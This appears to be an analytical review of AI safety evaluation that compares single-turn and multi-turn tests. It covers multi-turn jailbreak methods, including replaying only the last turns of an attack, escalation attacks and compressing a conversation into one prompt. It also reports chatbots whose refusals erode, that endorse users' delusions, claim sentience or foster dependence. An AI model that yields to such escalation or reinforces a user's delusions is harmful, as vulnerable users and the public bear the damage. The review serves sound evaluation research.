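The users in DailySafe mean no harm, and the model fails if it overlooks a hazard. In one case, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to cut tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty. The test has 195 such conversations, each with three or four user messages and at least one photograph. Deng and colleagues also put all the messages and images of each conversation into one request, in their original order. Averaged over 16 models, the share of cases handled safely barely changed, from 57.4% to 56.2%. But six of the models changed by more than five points, three in each direction:

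| Model | Safe in conversation | Safe in one request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.77% | 77.26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.71% | 87.35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.91% | 88.21% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.03% | 31.62% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 45.81% | 36.07% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 30.60% | 19.83% |

The other ten changed by less than three points, which could easily be chance. A tester who tried only Gemini 3.5 Flash would have concluded that separate turns make models less safe, and one who tried only MiMo-V2.6-Flash would have concluded the opposite.

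The scoring should, if anything, have made the single request look safer. A conversation counted as unsafe if any reply gave unsafe guidance, even if the model later corrected itself, while the single request had only one reply that could fail. Deng and colleagues point out that the single request also gave the model no chance to step in earlier.

Peart and colleagues found a much larger effect, in the same direction for all six models they tested. Both versions of their test used the same everyday conversation, and the researchers scored the model's reply at turn 21. The user mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the message at turn 21 or spread over the conversation. Three mental health support workers had set the standard for a good response. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met it in 26% to 59% of conversations when the signs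 came together, but only 3% to 6% when they were spread out. The two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, met it in 68% to 97% when the signs came together and 59% to 87% when they were spread out.

Because the everyday conversation is the same in both versions, its length can't explain the drop. But spreading the signs out also moves most of them away from the message the model is answering, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that distance from the effect of the division into turns. The conversations in DailySafe are much shorter, and the last request usually bears directly on the hazard, which may be why the form mattered less there.

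### How many of the messages an attack needs

A tester can also measure how much of a conversation an attack needs. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) took finished multi-turn attacks and replayed only the last few user messages in a new conversation. They kept the messages' wording but let the model write new replies. If the replay got about the same score from the judge as the original, the later messages could work without the earlier ones.

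Suppose the original attack reached a score of v at turn j. Let v′ₖ be the score when the tester replays only the last k user messages up to that turn, and let ε be the largest drop in score that the tester will accept. The effective horizon is the shortest replay that works:

H = the smallest k for which v′ₖ ≥ v − ε

The effective-horizon ratio is H / j. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed all its messages, and a lower ratio means it would have worked without some of the early ones.

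In one five-turn attack, the judge's scores were 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5, where 5 counts as success. The last message scored 4 when sent alone in a new conversation, and the last two messages together scored 5. The attack therefore needed only its last two turns, so the effective horizon is 2 and the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4.

Wei and colleagues did this for successful attacks by two automated attackers, X-Teaming and TROJail, each against a different Llama model. They gave each attacker 200 harmful goals and up to five turns per goal. For two-turn attacks, the average ratios were 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of the X-Teaming cases and 64% of the TROJail cases. For longer attacks, the averages were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. Few X-Teaming attacks had succeeded at turn five, so the team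 reran that attacker on 1,500 goals. The 111 five-turn successes had an average ratio of 0.51, or between two and three messages out of five.

Even if a message works on its own, the attacker may have needed the earlier ones to find it. Wei and colleagues distinguish between the turns an attacker needs to find a message and the turns needed for that message to work. In the detective novel example, the assistant might decline to discuss the doctor's alibi at turn three but talk freely about the gardener's at turn four. The tester then writes a fifth message about the gardener that gets the murderer's name. Anyone could now send that message in a new conversation, perhaps with the same result, but the tester would not have thought of it without the earlier replies.

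A tester estimating how much work a new attack takes should count every turn, including those that only helped the attacker learn. The shorter count, which leaves those turns out, is more relevant for estimating the danger once the attack is public and others can copy it.

The ratio is also biased towards short replays. Wei and colleagues take the shortest replay that works, but a short replay can succeed by luck even when the attack usually needs a longer one. Suppose all five messages always succeed, while any shorter replay succeeds only 20% of the time. A tester who tries each length once will get an average ratio of 0.67, even though removing the first message makes the attack fail four times out of five. "About half" may therefore understate how much history these attacks need to work reliably. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays for a more robust estimate.

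The result also depends on the judge and the tolerance. If the tester in the five-turn example accepted a drop of one point, the last message alone would be enough and the ratio would be 0.2. If no replay works, even with all the messages, the ratio is undefined and can't be included in the average. Because Wei and colleagues remove messages only from the beginning, an attack that needs only its first and last messages would still have a ratio of 1.

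### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also test open models by reading the numbers a model computes for each token. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on these numbers to distinguish harmful from harmless replies in single-turn exchanges. They then applied the classifiers to the final replies of five successful escalations against Llama 3 8B and a hardened version of that model.

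The researchers kept the text of each final reply fixed and varied only what came before it. The classifiers labelled many of the reply's tokens as harmful when it followed the plain request, but far fewer when it followed the conversation. The share tended to fall as more turns were included, and for four of the five conversations, the sharpest drop usually came from adding just one earlier turn. The models therefore process the same words differently depending on what came before, which may help explain why training against single-turn attacks transfers poorly to conversations.

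The division into turns isn't necessarily responsible for this. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put each conversation into one user message, including the model's earlier replies, the classifiers gave almost the same results and the attack generally still worked. They also hid the earlier replies from the model while it processed the final one. This raised the share of tokens labelled harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others, where the user's messages probably had the most influence on the labels.

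These findings are tentative because they come from only five conversations and one family of models. The classifiers may also have responded to some other difference between single-turn examples and long conversations, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

Husieva and Alvarez used three attacks and three models, and measured the models' internal activity at the end of the user's message instead of during the reply. They could distinguish harmful from harmless conversations best when the model had the full history. Removing the history or putting the whole conversation into one message generally made this harder, so in their data the division into turns did affect the internal activity. They also found that the signal of harmfulness grew stronger over the conversation, which seems to contradict the result from the five escalations. But the strongest signal came from a measure they had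 derived from multi-turn attacks, and a classifier trained on single-turn examples could easily miss it. Their analysis is correlational, so it doesn't show that the signal affects whether the model complies.

Testers can check whether a model's own earlier replies matter without access to its internals. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of ordinary tasks, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. This keeps the turns but removes the content of the model's earlier replies. If a model in a safety test still gave a harmful reply after this change, the user's messages would be enough to elicit it without the model's earlier answers.

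Two other studies of ordinary tasks suggest that models often don't need their own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that responses were often about as good when the model saw only the user's earlier messages, but considerably worse when it saw no history. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), keeping the replies hurt performance. Across all the models tested, a model solved a task only in a fresh prompt without the replies in 34 cases, and only with the dialogue history in 5. These results don't show whether a model's earlier replies also weaken its refusals, since a reply that makes arithmetic harder could make a refusal more or less likely.

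### When a one-message version works

These results bear on a common inference: a one-message version of the attack works, so the harm isn't really multi-turn. The argument has two premises:

1. The one-message version has the same content as the conversation.
2. The model gives the same harmful reply to both.

So, for this content, the model doesn't need separate turns to produce the reply, but this doesn't show that the conversation was unnecessary.

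One reason is that the single message comes from the conversation. The one-message versions that Ha and colleagues tested began as successful human jailbreaks, whose writers had up to half an hour per goal and could read every reply. A fairer test would be the follow-up that Li and colleagues suggested, in which red teamers may use only a single turn. Wei and colleagues' distinction applies here too, since a message can work without the earlier conversation and still be very hard to find without it.

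Another objection is that ordinary users don't write such messages. A full one-message version includes the model's replies, which the user doesn't have until after the conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their version isn't a practical jailbreak because the attacker would have to write those replies. The objection is weaker if the single message contains only the user's side, as when the tester asks all five questions about the novel at once. It also matters less for determined attackers, who can copy a finished prompt from someone else. It is strongest for people in distress, who may never list all their troubles in one message. Their conversations may not lead to a harmful request either, so there may be no obvious attack to compress.

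The single message also removes the model's chances to stop partway. Suppose an assistant gives away the ending 90% of the time when all five questions arrive together, and just as often when a conversation reaches its fifth question. Suppose also that at each of the first four turns, there is a 20% chance that it detects where the questions are going and stops the conversation. Only 41% of conversations will reach the fifth question, and 37% will get the ending. The conversation succeeds less than half as often as the single message, even though the content is the same. A developer who tested only the single message would not know that the assistant could stop early, or that a later version had lost that ability.

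Early replies can also do harm. If the assistant reveals half of some dangerous information at turn three and refuses to give the rest at turn five, it has already done damage that it would have prevented by refusing a single message containing the whole request.

If a one-message version fails, that doesn't prove that the turns matter either. The format may have confused the model, or the model may have refused because the harmful purpose was more obvious with everything in one place. A single failure may also be bad luck, so both versions need the same number of tries. If the single message still fails, the tester can keep the turns but replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones. If the attack works in this form, it doesn't need the model's own words, and the conversation more likely succeeded because the user's messages were sent separately.

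The comparison matters to a developer mainly because it affects the remedy. If the one-message version works as well as the conversation, the developer can reasonably start by training the model to refuse the combined content, although the results from 2024 suggest that this fix may not carry over to the conversation. If only the conversation works, the developer has to train and test on conversations, including the turns at which the model could have stopped.

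## Whether a model's first reply predicts its later ones

Simulating conversations takes more time and money than sending single prompts, so a single-turn score would be useful if it predicted how a model behaves in conversation. It could predict the failure rate, so that a developer who measures 2% failures on single prompts knows roughly what to expect over ten turns. Or it could predict only how models rank, so that the model with the best single-turn score is also the safest in conversation.

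Single-turn scores can rank models correctly by how often they fail in conversations without predicting the failure rates themselves. For example, three models might fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of single prompts but in 30%, 50% and 70% of conversations, respectively. The ranking is enough for a buyer who only has to choose between the three, but a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know its failure rate in conversations.

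### From the first reply to the fifty-first

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Parisa Salmani and Peter Lewis gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of each model then played a user who kept pursuing the request, without any special jailbreak technique. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

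In the shorter experiment, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step and the conversation continued from both, which gave 2,048 complete paths. Salmani and Lewis repeated this ten times for each model and request. Following every branch much further would have been impractical, so for the longer experiment they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

They measure length by "depth", which counts messages from zero. The opening request is depth 0 and the model's replies have odd numbers, so depth 11 is the sixth reply and depth 101 is the 51st. These are the shares of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

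| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The first reply was a poor predictor of how safe later replies would be. On the weapons request, all three models had a perfect score at first and lost 39 to 48 points by the sixth reply. Across all six rows, the safe share fell by 39 to 57 points over the first six replies and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45, so a test of six replies would have caught most of the decline.

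The first-reply rates also come from very few replies. Each branching conversation has two first replies, so ten conversations give 20. The rates of 85%, 90% and 100% on the medical request are 17, 18 and 20 safe replies. A model that is safe 90% of the time would get 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. Llama has the best first-reply rate on the medical request and GPT-OSS has the best rate at the sixth reply, but with three models and gaps this small, the change in order is weak evidence about ranking. Salmani and Lewis say they did not set out to rank the models.

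Two requests are too few to show how common such a decline is. Each model also plays its own attacker, so a more capable model may face a more persuasive user, and differences between the rows reflect both resistance and skill at attacking. The results also depend on one automated judge from the Llama Guard family, which wrongly flagged many harmless replies in the MultiBreak study. A judge may also be more likely to flag a harmless late reply if its input includes the earlier harmful material.

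The classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis infer that increasingly explicit requests can't explain the decline, and suggest that earlier requests and concessions may contribute. But they acknowledge that a message labelled safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly, and Karne found that a model answered indirect requests far more often than blunt ones, so the milder wording may be part of the cause. Sending some of the late messages alone in fresh conversations would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the earlier conversation.

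### Failures per turn and failures per conversation

The percentages in the table are rates per turn. Many other studies report the share of conversations with any failure, which behaves very differently as conversations get longer. The two measures are

fₜ = the share of replies at turn t that are harmful

F_T = the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply in turns 1 to T

F_T, the share of conversations with any failure by turn T, cannot decrease as T grows. It is at least as large as the highest per-turn rate and at most as large as the sum of the per-turn rates. If 10% of replies are harmful at each of six turns, F_6 is 10% if the same conversations fail every time, 60% if no conversation fails twice, and 47% if failures are independent, by the any-of-K formula.

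A rise from 10% at the first turn to 47% by the sixth may therefore reflect only the extra chances, as with repeated plain requests. The per-turn rate doesn't have this problem, because each turn has its own denominator. If the share of safe replies falls from turn to turn, that is evidence of erosion, in the sense that something about the later turns makes harmful replies more likely, whether it is the history or the wording of the later messages.

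There is a complication when testers also count the replies after a conversation's first failure. Suppose the tester of the detective-novel assistant asks for the murderer's name six times in the same conversation. Once the assistant has given the name, it may well repeat it in every later reply, and the judge will count each of these as another leak. The per-turn rate will then rise even if the assistant's refusals are as firm as ever in the conversations where it hasn't yet given the name. In all three of these invented cases, 47% of conversations have at least one leak by the sixth reply:

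| Pattern | Leaks at reply 1 | Leaks at reply 6 | Leaks at reply 6 where there was none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply has the same independent chance of a leak | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The chance of a first leak is constant, and every later reply repeats it | 10% | 47% | 10% |
| The assistant's refusals weaken | 0% | 27% | 27% |

The second and third patterns differ only in the last column. The conversation matters in both, but for the second pattern the developer should teach the model to recover after a mistake, while for the third the developer should make the model refuse as firmly the sixth time as the first.

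Salmani and Lewis count all replies, including those after the first failure. This could explain the whole early decline for Gemma on the medical request. If 15% of the still-safe conversations failed at each turn and none recovered, 38% (0.85⁶) would still be safe at the sixth reply, which is the rate they found.

This explanation fits the other rows less well. In four of the six, no first reply was unsafe, which makes 80 consecutive safe replies. If the chance of a first failure were the same at every reply, it would have to be about 8% to 13% to produce the rates reported at the sixth reply. At 10%, 80 consecutive safe replies would happen less than once in 4,000 tries. The models' refusals therefore probably did weaken in at least some of these conversations.

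A constant risk of permanent failure doesn't fit the results either. If models had a 10% chance of a first failure at each reply and never recovered, fewer than 1% of conversations would still be safe at the 51st reply, but the actual rates were 15% to 44%. Either the models often returned to refusing after a failure, or they resisted the pressure throughout some conversations. The per-turn rates are consistent with both explanations. Salmani and Lewis recommend that evaluations also consider the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery after partial compliance, which would help distinguish the two.

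### The order of the models

Ranking models requires a sample of more than three. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on risks to Chinese teenagers, such as meeting online contacts in person or overspending on livestream gifts. Their benchmark has 715 single-turn items and 100 scripted four-turn conversations. A language model scored each single-turn reply, and each conversation as a whole, from −2 (clearly contributes to the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful).

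They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and dᵢ the difference between model i's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73, which sounds fairly reassuring, but several models moved a long way:

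| Model | Single-turn rank | Multi-turn rank | Single replies scored below zero | Conversations scored below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1 | 3 (tied) | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 2 | 6 | 20.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3 | 8 | 22.1% | 53.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 6 | 1 | 35.5% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 8 | 5 | 42.2% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | 13 | 58.9% | 93.0% |

Most of the agreement between the two tests comes from the lowest-scoring models. The same four models have the lowest average scores in both tests, in nearly the same order. Among the other nine, the correlation calculated from the published averages is only 0.20. On this evidence, a single-turn score can rule out the weakest models but doesn't help much in choosing among the rest, which is the choice most buyers face.

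Some of the changes in ranking are noise, since 100 conversations give wide error margins and the models in second to fifth place in conversation are too close to separate. Other changes are too large to be noise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite is well ahead of GLM-4-9B on single prompts but well behind it in conversation, and their confidence intervals don't overlap in either test. In Conley and Chang's results, too, two models with almost the same single-turn rate came first and last in conversation.

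The single-turn scores do no better at predicting the level. The share of negative scores was larger in conversation for nine of the 13 models and smaller for the other four. GLM-4-32B's share fell from 35.5% to 13.0%. The two tests use different items, so Wang and colleagues warn against reading the difference as the effect of adding turns. The judge was stricter than the one human annotator who checked it, giving the lower score in 38 of their 40 disagreements. That check didn't include any GLM models, so nobody has confirmed the judge's scores for the two models that improved most.

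Even the multi-turn ranking depends on the kind of conversation. GLM-4-32B leads overall, but it got negative scores in six of the ten conversations where the user builds a relationship and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. InternLM2.5-20B got negative scores in only four of those, but in six of the ten where a later message referred back to something risky without repeating it. InternLM2.5-20B could have ranked above GLM-4-32B on a benchmark with more conversations of the first kind.

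### Conversations that open harmlessly

A model's first reply can predict later failures only if the first prompt is difficult. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 three-turn conversations in Japanese, each designed to get the model to violate medical ethics. Two language models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). The median score was about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third.

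This looks like the decline that Salmani and Lewis found, but here the requests become more harmful as the replies get worse. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the user opens with a harmless academic question, moves to a creative framing and asks for something explicitly harmful only in the third message. The replies score 10, 6 and 1. The model might have answered the third message just as badly if it had been sent alone.

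A tester could get a more informative baseline by sending the models the 1,935 plain questions that Liu and colleagues turned into the conversations. Liu and colleagues had kept only questions that at least two of five models refused.

First replies also leave little room to tell models apart, since their median score is 9.5 out of 10, but later scores differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed above 9 on all three turns, while three models specialized in medicine fell below 4 by the third. Liu and colleagues also report the share of conversations with no severe failure, meaning that all three replies score above 2. It was above 85% for most of the commercial models and 13.5% for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model.

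The judges' scores differed from human annotators' scores by 1.5 points on average. That is more than the one-point drop between the second and third replies, but random errors largely cancel out over more than 50,000 replies per turn. A judge that became stricter as the requests became more explicit would be a bigger concern.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports single-turn and multi-turn scores in separate sections, as do the company's cards from June and July. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 94.67% of single harmful prompts, compared with 97.09% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, so its failure rate was nearly twice as high (5.33% against 2.91%). In multi-turn conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Someone predicting the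 multi-turn result from the single-turn one would have expected a more general decline.

The grading may explain part of the mismatch. Anthropic says it grades single-turn replies conservatively, and that the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, frequently while discouraging the act. Zvi Mowshowitz also noticed some slippage on harmlessness scores in the next release, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong.

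Even the ranking of models on single-turn tests depends on the product. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless rate of the five Claude models in the comparison. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, its rate is 99.53%, nearly the same as the highest. Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Fable 5.1 without the system prompt but lower on claude.ai. A single-turn score from one setting may therefore fail to predict even the single-turn score in another.

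Anthropic scores single replies in one test and whole conversations in the other, which makes the gap between the two rates hard to interpret. A model that gave harmless replies 94.67% of the time, independently at every turn, would get through a five-turn conversation without a failure only 76% of the time. A multi-turn score of 76% would look like a serious decline even though no reply was riskier than the first.

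Comparing two models' scores is safer when both come from the same test and chart. Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores across risk areas, and it changes its tests between releases. The card's influence operations test, for example, is new and counts partial help as harmful.

Anthropic's policy experts described later failures more directly than the rates do. They saw Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, sometimes help before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relax a limit it had already set. The first mistake can happen in a first reply, but the second requires an earlier reply that set the limit, so no single-turn score could have revealed it.

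OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers, including severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. That helps a buyer choose between them, but it doesn't show how much either model's safety changes over a conversation. In the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution would apply to first replies.

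Developers that already run multi-turn tests could make their single-turn and multi-turn scores comparable with little extra work. Anthropic, for example, could send each simulated user's objective as a plain request and publish the result alongside that of the full conversation. Developers could also use their existing transcripts to report the failure rate at each turn, both among all conversations and among those with no earlier failure.

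## Harms that no single prompt can ask for

A reader of a mystery novel can ask the publisher's assistant for the murderer's name in one message. Suppose another reader begins to suspect that the novel contains coded messages about his family. He asks the assistant about a character who has his sister's name, then about a date that matches his birthday, and each time the assistant agrees that the coincidence is striking. After three weeks he is certain, though none of his messages asked for a delusion. A tester could ask for one outright ("Over the next month, convince me that this book is about me"), but the assistant would probably decline or treat the request as a joke, and the tester would learn very little about how it responds to weeks of questions like the reader's.

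Cases like this make the best argument against single-turn baselines:

1. Some harms consist in the course of a conversation, not in any one reply.
2. A message that names such a harm asks for something the affected user never asks for.
3. The reply to that message therefore reflects a different disposition, or tendency to respond, from the one that does the damage.

If this is right, the single-turn and multi-turn rates measure different things, and subtracting one from the other makes no sense. But the premises are much stronger for some harms than for others, and the conclusion applies to fewer of the tests called single-turn baselines than it seems to.

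### Replies that are right on day 2 and wrong on day 25

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The messages come from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and moves from odd experiences to psychotic ideas, some of them about AI. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on how far the model had gone towards treating his state as a mental health problem. The results for six of the models were:

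| Model | First day it treated his state as a mental health problem | First day it suggested less contact with chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | never | never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | never | never |

This supports the first premise, because the quality of a reply depends on when it comes. A relaxed answer may be fine on day 2 and negligent on day 25. Responding early isn't always better, and Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response as premature. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 3 each mentioned professional help exactly once, on day 3. A tester who scored only that day's replies would have given both models credit for mentioning it.

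The study has only one conversation per model, so some of these dates could be luck. The man's messages also stay the same whatever the model replies. The test therefore measures how soon a model changes its approach but can't show whether its replies would have made a real person worse.

The first premise does not hold for every harm in such conversations. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, opened a new conversation with Grok 4.1 Fast, posing as a user who planned to cut off his family to focus on a "mission". Grok explained how to do it, including blocking texts and changing phone numbers. A reader can see what is wrong with that reply without any earlier messages.

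### Questions that affected users do ask

The second premise is plausible for the start of a conversation. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether AI psychosis should be a distinct clinical entity, describes most cases as beginning with innocuous everyday use and then drifting gradually. Later, though, the same people may ask direct questions, such as whether to stop their medication or hide their beliefs from a psychiatrist. A tester can send each of these questions as a single message in a fresh conversation.

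Nicholls and colleagues did this with 12 messages. They sent each one to five models with no history, after the first 50 turns of a conversation about living in a computer simulation, and after all 116 turns. One of the researchers had written the user's side of that conversation as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, and GPT-5 Instant had written the replies. By the end, the chatbot had taken a name and claimed to be conscious. Human raters scored each new reply from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true or adding to it.

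GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history, the worst of the five models, and its scores did not change significantly with more history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had low risk scores overall and intervened more to protect the user as the history grew.

Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the model. GPT-4o is much riskier than its reply in a fresh conversation suggests, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 offer some protection that their replies in a fresh conversation don't show. One message was enough to find the problem with Grok.

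These results come from a single long conversation, with one reply for each combination of model, message and history. Five repeats of two of the combinations gave largely consistent replies. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history preceded it, which could have affected their scores. The history also became more delusional as it grew longer, so either change could explain the rise in GPT-4o's score.

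### Nineteen people's chat logs

Scripts and role play can't show how these conversations go in real life. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. A language model labelled every message for 28 kinds of behaviour and agreed with the majority of human annotators 77.9% of the time on a sample. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages and found that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

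Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, so the percentages can't be used to estimate rates among ordinary users. The logs alone also can't show whether the chatbots strengthened the delusions or only went along with them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate these possibilities with a statistical model of almost the same set of messages. In the model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so, and this influence fades with each turn. For a chatbot message,

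log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the baseline, z₁ a running total of the user's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ the same for the chatbot's own. Older messages count for less in both totals, and β₁ and β₂ set the strength of each influence. A second equation of the same form covers the user's messages. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
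|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot that fades almost at once. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages has a weaker effect at any one moment, but it lasts much longer and adds up to the largest influence of the four. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this consistency raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold.

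This is the best quantitative support for the argument against single-turn baselines. When a tester sends one delusional message in a fresh conversation, only the effect in the first row of the table can occur. The chatbot has no earlier messages to be consistent with, so the effect in the last row is absent.

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version in which the chatbot has no influence on the user. It fitted much worse, with a test statistic of 2,988 for the difference. A value of around 3 would be typical if the chatbot's messages didn't help to predict the user's. As they acknowledge, better prediction doesn't show that the chatbot influenced the user. If a conversation turns to a delusional topic and stays there for an hour, both sides' delusional messages will cluster in that hour, and the chatbot's earlier messages will seem to influence its later ones even if they had no effect.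 Settling this would take an experiment that induced delusions in people, which would be unethical.

### Replaying the logs to other models

A tester can experiment on the chatbot's side of a conversation without involving new users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from 18 of these users. It gave each tested model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages, scored the model's reply for a delusion-linked behaviour, and then moved on to the user's next message. It never added the replies to the history, so each one is a separate answer to something a real person wrote.

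On the stretches chosen for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, GPT-5.4 showed it in 15.6% of replies and GPT-4o in 50.3%. The rate was 86.2% in the original replies, even though GPT-4o wrote most of those too. Part of the drop in the replay comes from selection, because the team picked stretches in which the chatbot had behaved badly. The original users may also have had system prompts or stored memories that the replay lacked.

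To test the effect of history, the team placed up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each stretch. With 350 more messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%.

The first percentage includes all stretches, while the second includes only those with at least 350 messages before them. People may be in a worse state, or express themselves less clearly, that far into a conversation. The team repeated the analysis on a fixed set of stretches for two other measures, delusional behaviour and discouraging violence. When choosing stretches, they favoured ones that made sense without the earlier conversation, so the test may understate how much history matters elsewhere.

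They also tried to separate the length of the history from the chatbot's earlier conduct, using the regression

y = α + β_d(N/100) + β_p(p/0.1)

where y is the probability of the behaviour, N the number of added messages, and p the share of earlier chatbot replies that already showed the behaviour. With p held constant, another 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and expressions of attachment by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. The effects on flattery and similar behaviour, and on helping with harm, were too small to distinguish from zero.

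This suggests that the chatbot's own record is not the whole explanation. But 100 more messages from such a log also contain more of the user's beliefs, moods and plans, which the regression doesn't hold constant, so it can't show that length alone has an effect.

### Emotional dependence

Dependence fits the first two premises better than delusion does. It is a state of a person, and even a complete transcript may not reveal it. An hour with a chatbot every evening could be a pastime for someone with plenty of friends but a serious problem for someone who has stopped seeing their friends. People also don't usually ask a chatbot to make them dependent on it.

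In the 19 users' logs, Moore, Anthis and colleagues found that after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages, controlling for the message's position in the conversation. When users expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next three messages. This pattern could arise because romantic talk keeps people engaged, or because people who are already attached talk longer and more romantically. To show that a chatbot makes people dependent, researchers would need to follow users over time and compare them with people who use a different chatbot or none.

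Testers can still measure behaviour that plausibly contributes to dependence, and much of it is visible in one reply. *EUDAIMONIA* checks replies for flattery, claims to have feelings, hooks that prolong the conversation, and offers to stand in for human relationships, among other things. Its main test uses 969 opening messages based on real conversations with ChatGPT, about two thirds of them rewritten to make violations more likely. The tester sends the kind of message a lonely or chatty person might send and checks the reply, without having to ask for dependence.

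The researchers then tested whether this opening-message score holds up later in a conversation. They found 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean but a later one broke a requirement. Sixteen models wrote their own reply at every turn, always with ChatGPT's original replies as the history. These are the shares of checks that some of the models failed:

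| Model | Opening messages | Continued conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.9% | 68.5% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.73 across the 15 models tested both ways. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra come first and second in both. But GPT-4o rises from tenth to fourth, and Claude Opus 4.6 falls from sixth to 14th, mainly because it flatters users and imitates casual human speech far more often in the continued conversations.

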